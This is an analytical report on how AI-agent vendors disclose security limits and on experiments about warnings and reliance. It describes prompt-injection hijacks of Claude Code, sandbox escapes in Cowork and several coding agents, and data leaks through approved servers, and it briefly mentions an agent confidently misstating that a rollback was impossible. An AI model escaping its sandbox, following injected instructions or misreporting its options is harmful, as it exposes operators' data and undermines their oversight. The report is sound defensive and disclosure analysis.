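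The researchers promised to keep companies' comments confidential, so readers can't see which entries a company disputed or how the researchers responded. Some of the published wording is also tentative. In the AI Agent Index's *watsonx Orchestrate* entry, they write that there "doesn't seem to be" a way to stop IBM's agent once it has started, and they assume that usage monitoring is available. IBM has since confirmed in *Now GA* that customers can monitor live agents, but that doesn't show that customers can stop them.

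The Index also predates some of the most useful disclosures about coding agents. In 2026 Anthropic published miss rates for auto mode and commissioned outside tests of it, and OpenAI published miss rates for Auto-review. These results describe parts of the agents themselves, a kind of disclosure the Index found to be rare. Both companies already published more than most, so the results aren't evidence that other developers have caught up.

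## Warnings, risk labels and disputed vulnerability reports

A limit described in the documentation helps only the operators who read it. OpenAI and Microsoft have also tried to warn people who are about to turn on a risky feature. These warnings cover risks the vendor already knows about and has decided to accept. When an outside researcher finds a new way past a control, the vendor must decide whether to fix the flaw or accept that risk too, and operators may not learn of the decision until the researcher publishes the vendor's reply.

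### Two warnings about risky settings

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels in February 2026 for a short list of features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) uses internet access in Codex as its example. This access is off by default, and developers can turn it on in a settings screen that shows the label and explains what will change, what the risks are and when the access is appropriate. The screen also has controls that reduce the risk, including a list of allowed domains.

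OpenAI says it uses the labels because some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, and users should be able to decide whether to accept those risks. It promises to remove a label once it judges that the risk is low enough for general use, but doesn't say what evidence it would need, so an operator who sees a label removed can conclude only that OpenAI's assessment has changed.

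The label also has only one level. OpenAI's Codex documentation applies it both to ordinary network access and to the option that removes the sandbox and the approval prompts. For the build-repair agent, network access might mean read requests to a single package registry, while the second option would give a hijacked agent access to the whole build server. The documentation calls the second option "not recommended", but an operator who looks only at the labels would think the two were equally risky.

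Copilot Actions is an experimental Windows agent that clicks and types in a user's apps and works with their files. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that hostile content in a document or on the screen could override the agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. Microsoft published the page on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 17 November and 5 December.

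The setting is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. It then applies to everyone who uses the computer, including people who never saw the warning. Agents can get read and write access to six personal folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. For earlier test versions of Windows, the page lists only one way to limit this access, which is to turn the whole setting off. Newer versions ask for consent and let people set each agent's access to always allow, ask every time or never allow.

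Microsoft has also softened its advice. Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users* quotes an earlier version of the page: "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". The December version recommends that people read the page and understand those implications.

### Whether warnings shift responsibility to users

Microsoft's critics asked why technology companies release features before they can understand and contain the dangers, according to OODA Loop's *Critics scoff after Microsoft warns AI feature can infect machines*. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks*, complained that Microsoft had not explained how people should keep their devices safe and had declined to do so when a reporter asked.

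Other articles were more favourable. *Microsoft tries to head off the "novel security risks" of Windows 11 AI agents* took the long support page and the off-by-default setting as signs that Microsoft had learned from the botched release of Recall, an earlier Windows feature that collected users' data. TechRadar's *I get why some people are suddenly freaking out about AI agents* shared the worry but advised against panic, tracing the controversy to an update of a page that had been public since October. Vendors may disclose less in future if news coverage turns a support page into an "urgent warning" about a feature that is off by default and still in testing.

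In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the security company PromptArmor argued that warnings can shift responsibility unfairly. Anthropic had told users of Claude Cowork to avoid giving it access to sensitive files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor agreed with Willison that this isn't fair to people who don't program. It also pointed out that Anthropic was encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, where many probably keep sensitive files. It gave this as its reason for publishing a demonstration of the risk.

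The objection is strong because users could follow Anthropic's advice only by giving up something the product was for. A warning is fairer when people can act on it and still use the product. OpenAI's label does reasonably well by this standard, since the build-repair agent's operator can either approve one registry or install packages during setup and then leave internet access off. Microsoft's warning was weak when users' main choice was whether to use the feature. It improved when they could limit an agent's access to their folders, because that reduces the damage from an attack even if they can't recognise it.

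Someone can turn on Codex's network access in a configuration file without opening the settings screen. An automated pipeline can also keep using a setting long after the person who read the warning has changed jobs.

Along with the labels, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that blocks several ways of sending data out, for example by letting ChatGPT browse only saved copies of web pages. Willison (2026) praised the mode because it doesn't depend on a model to recognise attacks, but he also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended it for people whose identity or work puts them at higher risk. That may be sensible, since few people attract determined attackers, but it leaves most users with weaker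 protection. OpenAI says this less directly in its announcement than Willison does.

### Security boundaries and best-effort controls

A security boundary is a control whose failure the vendor treats as a vulnerability to be fixed. A best-effort control lowers risk, but the vendor doesn't treat every way around it as a vulnerability. The difference is in what the vendor commits to, so a good best-effort control may stop more attacks than a badly built boundary. Operators need to know which kind they have because they can expect a fix when a boundary fails but have to plan for failures of a best-effort control.

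Vercel, which hosts web applications, made an unusually clear commitment for Vercel Sandbox, its product for running code in isolation. It offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break the sandbox before September 2026. It required a live demonstration, explaining that "we need to see the boundary break".

Anthropic took a narrower view of its commitments in its replies to two reports. One came from Armadin, a company that sells simulated attacks. Armadin found that a program already running on a Windows computer could take control inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network limits. Armadin reported this on 20 March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Anthropic replied four days later that the finding didn't qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already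 be able to run code on the computer. Armadin published its findings on 1 July.

Anthropic's answer makes sense if the virtual machine is there to protect the computer from the agent. An attacker who can already run programs on the computer doesn't need to get past that protection and could probably read the user's files directly. Despite the "full sandbox escape" in the headline, Armadin's researchers got out of a restricted session into the rest of the virtual machine, but not onto the computer.

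Armadin mainly argues that intruders could use Cowork's virtual machine to hide from a company's security team. Virtual machines used to be mostly a tool for developers, but Cowork puts one on office workers' computers, and security software has trouble monitoring what happens inside it. This risk can exist even if Anthropic is right that nobody crossed its boundary, so companies should know about it before they install Cowork. Armadin advises companies that don't need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, which removes the virtual machine's supporting service.

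Later that month, Accomplish AI reported an attack in the other direction, from inside Cowork's virtual machine out to the computer. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that code inside the virtual machine on a Mac could reach files across the whole computer, including SSH keys. Anthropic's answer to Armadin wouldn't work here because this attack starts inside the virtual machine.

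### A bypass that was "working as designed"

The other report concerned auto mode, in which a classifier approves Claude Code's actions. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a request to summarise a web page could lead Claude Code, through a series of harmless-looking steps, to run an attacker's code. He tried three variants five times each, and 10 of the 15 attempts succeeded. Rehberger considers these results representative of a motivated attack but not a comprehensive measurement.

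The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience and the mode's classifier as a best-effort control that doesn't guarantee security. Crosley, also relying on Rehberger, writes that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". Anthropic didn't respond when The Register asked for comment, so Rehberger is the only public source for its reasoning.

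According to Crosley, the reasoning is that a classifier can't be expected to catch a determined attack whose individual steps look harmless. Crosley also says Anthropic sees operating system isolation and egress control as the real boundary, whereas The Next Web attributes that argument to Rehberger. The practical advice is the same either way. Willison (2026) agrees with Rehberger that if an agent might attract an attacker, the only safe way to run it is in a sandbox, with limited network access and no credentials within reach.

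They disagree more about what Anthropic had led people to expect. The month before auto mode became the default, Cat Wu of Anthropic said at a conference that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The August announcement then reported that none of the 720 injection attempts in an outside test had succeeded. Anthropic warned in the announcement's last paragraph that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", but didn't say that it might treat a successful attack as outside what it promises for auto mode.

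Rehberger thinks the test result of zero and the reply to his report are inconsistent. Crosley believes both can be accurate, but that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Willison later accepted a reader's point that supports Crosley's view, which was that Claude never obeyed an instruction planted by the attacker and that the surrounding files made an ordinary command dangerous. A test of planted instructions wouldn't measure this, so its result could be correct and still give users too much confidence.

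In a few runs, after the attack had succeeded, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's classifier blocked the command. Stopping a program can look destructive to a reviewer without access to the agent's reasons. An operator therefore needs a way to shut the agent down from outside.

Anthropic's reply matters more because auto mode is now the default for many Claude Code users. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps. Many people will therefore depend on a best-effort control without having chosen it, and some of them won't be programmers.

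On 1 September, six days after Rehberger published, Anthropic stopped auto mode from automatically approving three kinds of action, including attempts to evade network limits, unless the operator has marked them as expected. The same release added a one-time prompt before the agent first reads a file outside its working directories. Crosley points out that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that either change would have stopped Rehberger's attack. When a vendor has declined a report, a later update in the same area may not fix the reported problem.

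### Fixed, downgraded or still waiting

Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring developers' computers, tested several coding agents over a few months. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven findings. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or treated as safe, rather than breaking the sandbox directly.

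The table gives the vendors' answers as Pillar reports them. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Operators can check the catalogue against the software versions they use.

| Product | Kind of gap | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach a powerful service outside the sandbox | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Codex CLI | It judged a command safe by its name and ignored the arguments | Fixed, with a bounty for a high-severity bug; CVE pending |
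| Cursor | An outside program ran a file the agent had changed | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | The sandbox rules missed version-control data stored under another name | Fixed; CVE pending |
| Cursor | Project settings could start commands outside the sandbox | Fixed, with a CVE |
| Google Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything except a list of blocked operations | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |
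| Google Antigravity | An outside program ran a task the agent had written | Accepted as valid, but downgraded |

Google told Pillar that the two Antigravity findings were hard to exploit. For one of them, it said an attacker would need to deceive the developer or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google didn't patch either, and Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk these agents create.

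How hard these flaws are to exploit depends on the deployment. A developer who works only on private code might rarely encounter hostile text. The build-repair agent reads such text as part of its job, in a repository its operator has good reason to trust. Google's rating may be reasonable for an average user but too low for an operator like this one.

Vendors also differ in how they treat similar gaps. Pillar lists the route through Docker, a powerful local service, as fixed, whereas Anthropic documents access to Docker as a danger of one Claude Code setting. A fix protects people who never read the documentation, while a documented setting lets operators who need Docker keep using it but relies on them to understand the danger. The table gives one status for three products, so operators can't tell from it whether the fix covers each of them.

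In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that Vercel had not yet fixed. The flaw let a program inside the sandbox use an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman says in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) that Vercel needed time because it didn't yet know how to patch the flaw. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out.

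Vercel does document a related limit. The sandbox's firewall checks the hostname a program asks to connect to, but it doesn't control which application behind that address answers. An operator who read this would know that an approved domain could be a way out of the sandbox, but not that an approved server might forward data elsewhere.

Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* also recommends keeping credentials outside the sandbox and letting the firewall add them to approved requests. For an operator who does this, AIR's leak is less serious because the sandbox contains no credentials to steal, though source code and customer data inside it could still leak.

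### When to publish a gap

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and withholds the details until the vendor has fixed it or an agreed deadline has passed. The main reason to wait is that attackers also read security reports. Mike Riemer, chief technology officer of the software company Ivanti, says in ClawdBytes' *Claude Code Copilot and Codex got haked attackers went for the credentials* (2026) that attackers work out flaws from patches within 72 hours. If a report with a working method were published before there was a patch, they would not need to do that work.

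Riemer's claim is also an argument against fixing flaws quietly. If attackers can learn about a flaw by studying the patch, silence mainly keeps the information from operators, who then don't know that an update is urgent. In *Even Claude agrees*, Lyons (2026) reports a complaint from Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, that Anthropic fixed bypasses of Claude Code's network sandbox twice in five months without issuing a CVE or an advisory specific to Claude Code. One of the latest bugs could have let a program send credentials or source code to any server. Anthropic treated the sandbox as a boundary by fixing the flaws, but an operator who had delayed updating wouldn't have known about the danger.

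Unlike a vulnerability that can be patched, a design limit has no fix coming, so delaying disclosure only leaves operators unprotected. Attackers can often work out the limit from how the product behaves. OpenAI's warning about DNS rebinding in Codex is a good example of how to disclose a design limit, because it explains why the check can fail and what protections operators can add.

Researchers can explain how an agent works without disclosing every security issue they know about. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, for example, describes Cowork's architecture in detail but leaves out several security issues that Pluto was still discussing with Anthropic.

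Deciding when to disclose a flaw is harder if the vendor doesn't intend to fix it. Like any unpatched flaw, Rehberger's attack gives attackers a working method, but Anthropic has no patch planned that would justify delaying publication. If Rehberger had never published it, people would have kept relying on the classifier to stop attacks it isn't meant to stop. But publishing it also gave attackers a method that may keep working.

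Most operators need to know that auto mode can approve a series of harmless-looking steps that ends in hostile code, and that a sandbox with limited network access would contain much of the damage. Anthropic could put this in its documentation without explaining how to build the attack, which most operators don't need to know. A vendor that decides not to fix a flaw should immediately document it as a design limit, because the vendor's documentation reaches more operators than a researcher's blog does.

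Researchers still have reason to publish details after a vendor declines a report. A vendor that denies the vulnerability exists has little basis for asking them to keep it secret, and other people need the details to judge the dispute. Armadin's account, for example, is detailed enough to show that its escape ended inside the virtual machine, which supports part of Anthropic's position.

Vercel's flaw falls in between, since Vercel reportedly wants to fix it but doesn't know how. A short public warning and advice to keep secrets out of the sandbox would help operators immediately, and the exact method could be withheld until a deadline. AIR published the general mechanism before there was a fix. Smalley doesn't report how long Vercel had known, so it's hard to say whether AIR waited long enough.

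An operator's response should depend on whether the vendor plans to fix the flaw. If a patch is due next week, the build-repair agent's operator can pause the agent until then. If the vendor has declined to fix the flaw, the operator needs a permanent change, such as moving the agent to a separate virtual machine that has no deployment token and can connect only to the services it needs.

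## Experiments on whether admitting limits changes trust and reliance

Experiments only partly support the idea that telling operators about an agent's limits makes them more careful. Warnings often lower trust, and a direct warning about a piece of code can change what developers do with it, but a sizeable minority accept the code anyway. None of the studies tests whether a vendor's disclosure leads to fewer stolen tokens or deleted databases, so any argument that disclosure makes agents safer has to combine evidence about different people and tools.

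### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, people's reliance is appropriate, or calibrated, when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude, because someone can distrust an agent and still approve everything it proposes.

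Suppose the build-repair agent proposes 100 repairs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a maintainer accepts or rejects each one. The table uses invented numbers to compare a general warning that the agent makes mistakes with a specific warning about the kind of repair it usually gets wrong.

| | Right repairs accepted | Wrong repairs accepted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
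|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 5% | 80% | 80 |
| General warning | 60 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 25% | 60% | 68 |
| Specific warning | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 5% | 30% | 90 |

The general warning makes the maintainer trust the agent less, so over-reliance falls but under-reliance rises. Whether that's an improvement depends on the costs. If *q* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *O* and *U* are the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, and *c*(*O*) and *c*(*U*) are the costs of each kind of mistake, the average loss per output is:

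loss = *q* × *O* × *c*(*O*) + (1 − *q*) × *U* × *c*(*U*)

Here the general warning prevents four bad acceptances and causes 16 unnecessary rejections. It is worthwhile only if accepting a bad repair does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That's likely if a bad repair could expose customers' data, but unlikely if it could only break the formatting of a help page.

An experiment that measures only trust can't distinguish the general warning from the specific one. A study that measures only over-reliance is also incomplete, because a tester who rejected every command would get a perfect score of zero. The 86% of dangerous commands that testers approved in Anthropic's August study is an over-reliance rate of this kind.

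### Experiments with other automated aids

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which Cameron University students looked at pictures of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

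Explaining a limit can therefore cause over-reliance as well as correct under-reliance. An operator who reads a clear explanation of why Claude Code's network filter can't see inside encrypted traffic might conclude that the designers have the problem under control, even though the operator still doesn't know how often the filter fails.

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested three ways of preparing people for the mistakes of an assistant that detected meeting requests in email: stating its accuracy, showing examples of how it worked, and letting people adjust its behaviour. This preparation significantly increased people's acceptance of the assistant. The result is encouraging for vendors that disclose limitations, but acceptance isn't the same as calibrated reliance, since people may accept a system without noticing its mistakes any more often.

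Kocielnik and colleagues also compared a version that avoided false alarms with one that avoided missing real requests. People judged the accuracy of the two versions very differently, which a single accuracy figure would not show. An operator of a permission classifier similarly needs both its miss rate and the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of mistaken reliance in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions each. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions, and a fourth group worked without it. For one group, half of the answers contained a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but", and the third saw no hedges. Everyone could also look things up elsewhere.

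First-person hedges reduced agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. People without the system got 74.2% right, so using this unreliable system didn't improve accuracy even with first-person hedges.

An exploratory analysis separates the questions the system got right from those it got wrong.

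| Group and type of answer | People correct when the system was right | People correct when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| System never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

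The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. It only made people more careful, as the general warning about the build-repair agent did. Impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the system was wrong, which is a small net gain for a system that is right half the time. If a system were right 80% of the time and people reacted in the same way, impersonal hedges would lower their overall accuracy by about six points, while first-person hedges would make almost no difference.

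Wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer, so hedges are more useful if they appear mainly on wrong answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". But *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, finds that agents rarely express uncertainty and that users typically catch errors only by inspecting the output. For example, Replit's agent expressed no doubt when it wrongly ruled out a rollback.

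*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested longer risk information, which is closer to what a vendor might put in its documentation, in an experiment with 500 people divided into five groups. One group saw only a generic disclaimer about AI health information. The others went through a series of cards about specific risks. The cards varied by group in whether they discussed health and whether they explained how language models cause the risks.

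The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and cards about health lowered it further. They didn't make people more confident overall about when to rely on AI, but participants who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who dislike analytical thinking became less so. If this carries over to agents, a security engineer and an office worker could react differently to the same page of documentation. The study didn't check whether anyone's decisions improved. It also required participants to spend at least five seconds on each card and rate its importance, whereas nobody makes operators read documentation that way.

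### Warnings and error estimates for developers

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) ran the most direct test of a warning for professional developers, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*. They divided 76 freelance developers among four conditions. In three of these, a manipulated assistant resembling ChatGPT suggested storing passwords with MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords easy to recover. The researchers tested requests to consider security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on password storage.

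All three measures improved security awareness, but 32% of the developers who received a notice about the insecure suggestion still accepted a weak solution. They mistakenly believed it was secure and often said they were confident in it.

This result is discouraging because the conditions favoured the warning. The warning concerned code the developer was using at that moment, and a quick search could confirm it. By contrast, a documentation page about a sandbox describes an attack that may never happen, and the operator may have read it months earlier. However, the freelancers were doing a task for a study, so no real users' passwords could leak. The sample was also small. If the four groups were equal in size and only one received the warning, the 32% represents about six people out of 19, and the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 54%.

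Telling developers what to do may work better than telling them what to distrust. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelancers a similar task with unmanipulated AI tools. Some were told "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", some were told to use AI, and others were told both or neither. The security instruction significantly improved the code, and adding the AI instruction didn't weaken its effect.

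The researchers also studied 21 computer science students. Across the two studies, participants said they were wary of AI's security advice because it might be outdated or contain vulnerabilities, yet they frequently pasted AI-generated code into their solutions, and their distrust didn't lead them to check it. One short sentence about the goal helped more than their distrust did, probably because it made security part of the task.

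These studies suggest that an agent's documentation should state each limit together with what the operator can do about it. The warning "the sandbox may not start" gives an operator only a reason to worry unless it is followed by an instruction such as "set `failIfUnavailable` to true in unattended builds". This is an inference from how developers write code, because nobody in the studies had to configure an agent.

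Some tools highlight the words in generated code that the model was least sure of. *HiLDe* (2025), which proposes a richer display with alternatives and explanations, describes an earlier experiment in which such highlighting gave programmers no advantage over plain code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) adds that cues aimed at likely errors can direct programmers' attention to them. This difference makes sense because a model may be unsure which of two equally good variable names to use, yet completely sure of a command that deletes the wrong folder. A vendor that publishes a number should therefore choose one that measures the failures operators care about, even if another is easier to produce.

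Stating a probability for each answer has shown some promise outside programming. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with help from an AI system. Those who saw the system's estimated probabilities recovered from 37.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a written explanation. They also agreed with fewer of its right answers (75.8% compared with 84.2%). The differences weren't statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that a fluent explanation could make errors harder to notice.

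None of these experiments tested how people respond to a long-run error rate for a security control, such as the miss rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. An experiment could give developers an agent to deploy, tell half of them that its classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in a test, and record how often each group removes credentials or limits network access. Without a study like this, it's hard to know whether the number makes operators more careful or reassures them that the classifier catches the other 83%.

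### Trust, confidence and checking

Asking developers how much they trust an agent is a poor way to learn how much they rely on it. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants saw AI advice with different levels of explanation and decided whether to accept a code change. Their stated trust didn't correlate with how often they followed the advice. With so few participants, a weak correlation could have gone undetected, but the result is a reason to be careful with studies that rely on trust questionnaires.

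Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe eye-tracking research on code labelled as written by a language model. Developers looked at the labelled code for longer and changed how they reviewed it, but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

A tool that helps people check an agent's work can be useful without raising their trust in the agent. *Rasoi* (2026) shows developers a visual comparison of how an agent has changed a program's structure. Ten of the 12 developers who tried it said it made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, and only two said it increased their trust in the agent. This is roughly what calibrated reliance requires, because a developer who understands a change can judge it on its merits. These self-reports don't show how many faulty changes the developers would have caught.

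### Developers who know about the risks

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that built Caper, describes a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The developers reported how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and changing production settings. Of the 203, 64% often did so for at least one kind.

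Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% (103 of 147) often approved something without close review, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjusted odds of often doing this were 2.76 times as high for the informed group (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

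The survey is evidence against the idea that informed developers will protect themselves at the approval prompt. It doesn't show that learning about an incident makes developers careless. Some may have learned about the risks because their own approvals went wrong, and others may work in a tightly restricted sandbox, where approving a command quickly is reasonable. Developers on safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

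Concern about risks was also inconsistently related to behaviour. More worried developers were somewhat more likely to take certain privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their prompts. But Wu and colleagues tested 80 pairings of a concern with a safeguard and found no significant association in any of them.

Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't necessarily review actions carefully either. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what changed) were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

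The survey relies on self-reports, and its sample wasn't representative of developers in general. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many of them completed too quickly to be credible. Still, it is the closest evidence here on whether awareness changes how professionals supervise agents, and it found no sign of greater care when they approve actions.

### How oversight changes with experience

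People also learn about an agent's limits by using it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

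That may be true, but there are other explanations. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who dislike the product also tend to leave before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been different from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same data more cautiously, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

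For security, the reasons people interrupt matter more than how often they do it. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous command doesn't appear among the common reasons. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. So a higher interruption rate mostly shows that people are steering the work, and is weak evidence that they would catch an attack or an accidental deletion.

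To interrupt an agent, someone also has to notice the problem in time, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Even a person who is watching may look in the wrong place. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent that operated websites. They were less likely to fall for manipulative designs than without the agent in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

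One sign of better calibration is that Anthropic's own staff relied on Claude more as it improved. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. To show that this reliance was calibrated, Anthropic would need evidence that staff intervened in the sessions that were going wrong and left the others alone.

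### From candour to safer deployment

The argument for disclosing an agent's limitations is that operators will read the disclosure, understand it, change their settings or checks, and lose less as a result. The evidence differs for each of these four steps.

| Step | Evidence from developers | Evidence from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Read the disclosure | No measurements | Experiments put the information in front of participants |
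| Understand it | Some freelancers believed code was secure despite a warning | Risk cards lowered trust but didn't make people surer when to rely on AI |
| Change settings or checks | Security instructions improved password code; worry about agents didn't go with using more safeguards | Hedges led some people to check other sources |
| Lose less | Technical tests show that some controls reduce harm; no data on operators' losses | Rules that people wrote themselves worked worse than approving each action |

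Users probably often miss disclosed limits because they don't read the documentation. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 more, and found that they understand agents mainly through what they can observe, such as outputs, changed files and logs. What agents do behind the scenes remains unclear to them. Someone who learns this way will discover that an agent writes bloated code, but not that its hooks run outside the sandbox, because that has no visible effect until something goes wrong. Documentation is most valuable for such hidden limits, but they give users no reason to consult it.

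The password experiments provide some evidence about understanding and behaviour change among professionals, but those professionals were writing the code themselves. Most of the detailed evidence comes from lay users answering medical questions or solving puzzles. Professional operators have more technical knowledge, which helped in the health experiment. They also work to deadlines, and practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that time pressure affects how closely they check an agent.

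The last step has the strongest technical evidence. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* found that cutting off the network greatly reduced the effects of attacks, so an operator who does that after reading a warning should be safer. But not every change helps. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues report an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software profession supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up. An operator who responds to a disclosure by setting rules can therefore still lose the protection by approving overreaching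 actions when prompted.

A disclosure loses some of its effect at each step between being published and preventing a leak, and these losses multiply. In an invented example, half of operators read that a token in the environment can leak, 70% of those understand it, half of those remove the token, and removing it prevents 90% of such leaks. The disclosure then prevents about 16% of leaks (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9). A safe default can prevent more leaks than an excellent warning because it doesn't depend on these steps. If Codex cloud removes a secret before the model starts, the operator benefits without reading anything.

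Publishing a limit can also help people who never read it, an important advantage that this calculation leaves out. A single security engineer can read Anthropic's page and enforce `failIfUnavailable` for a whole company through centrally managed settings. Researchers can test the vendor's statements, and journalists can repeat the ones that matter. Experiments on individuals don't measure these effects, so they may underestimate what disclosure achieves in large organisations. A freelancer who installs an agent alone benefits less from them.

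### Arguments against candour

People get used to frequent warnings, as they have to approval prompts in Claude Code. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found people paid less attention to browser warnings after seeing them repeatedly. Experienced developers also don't want constant interruptions. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often coding agents ask for input, 11 of 21 preferred to check in at milestones, and two wanted to hear from the agent only about something risky or unexpected. These concerns apply most to messages that appear all day, and much less to a page that an operator reads while setting up an agent or a label that appears only when someone turns on network access.

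Disclosure could also encourage carelessness. An operator may feel that reading the warnings has dealt with the risk, or a vendor may feel less pressure to fix a problem it has admitted. The evidence for this is indirect. In the terrain studies, explaining an aid's errors raised trust even in aids that didn't deserve it. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certification of an AI system raised people's trust before they used it and made them less vigilant. But a certificate is a reassurance, unlike a list of known bypasses, and their own risk cards lowered trust. The people most likely to become careless may be those who see that a vendor has published a long, serious document and don't read it.

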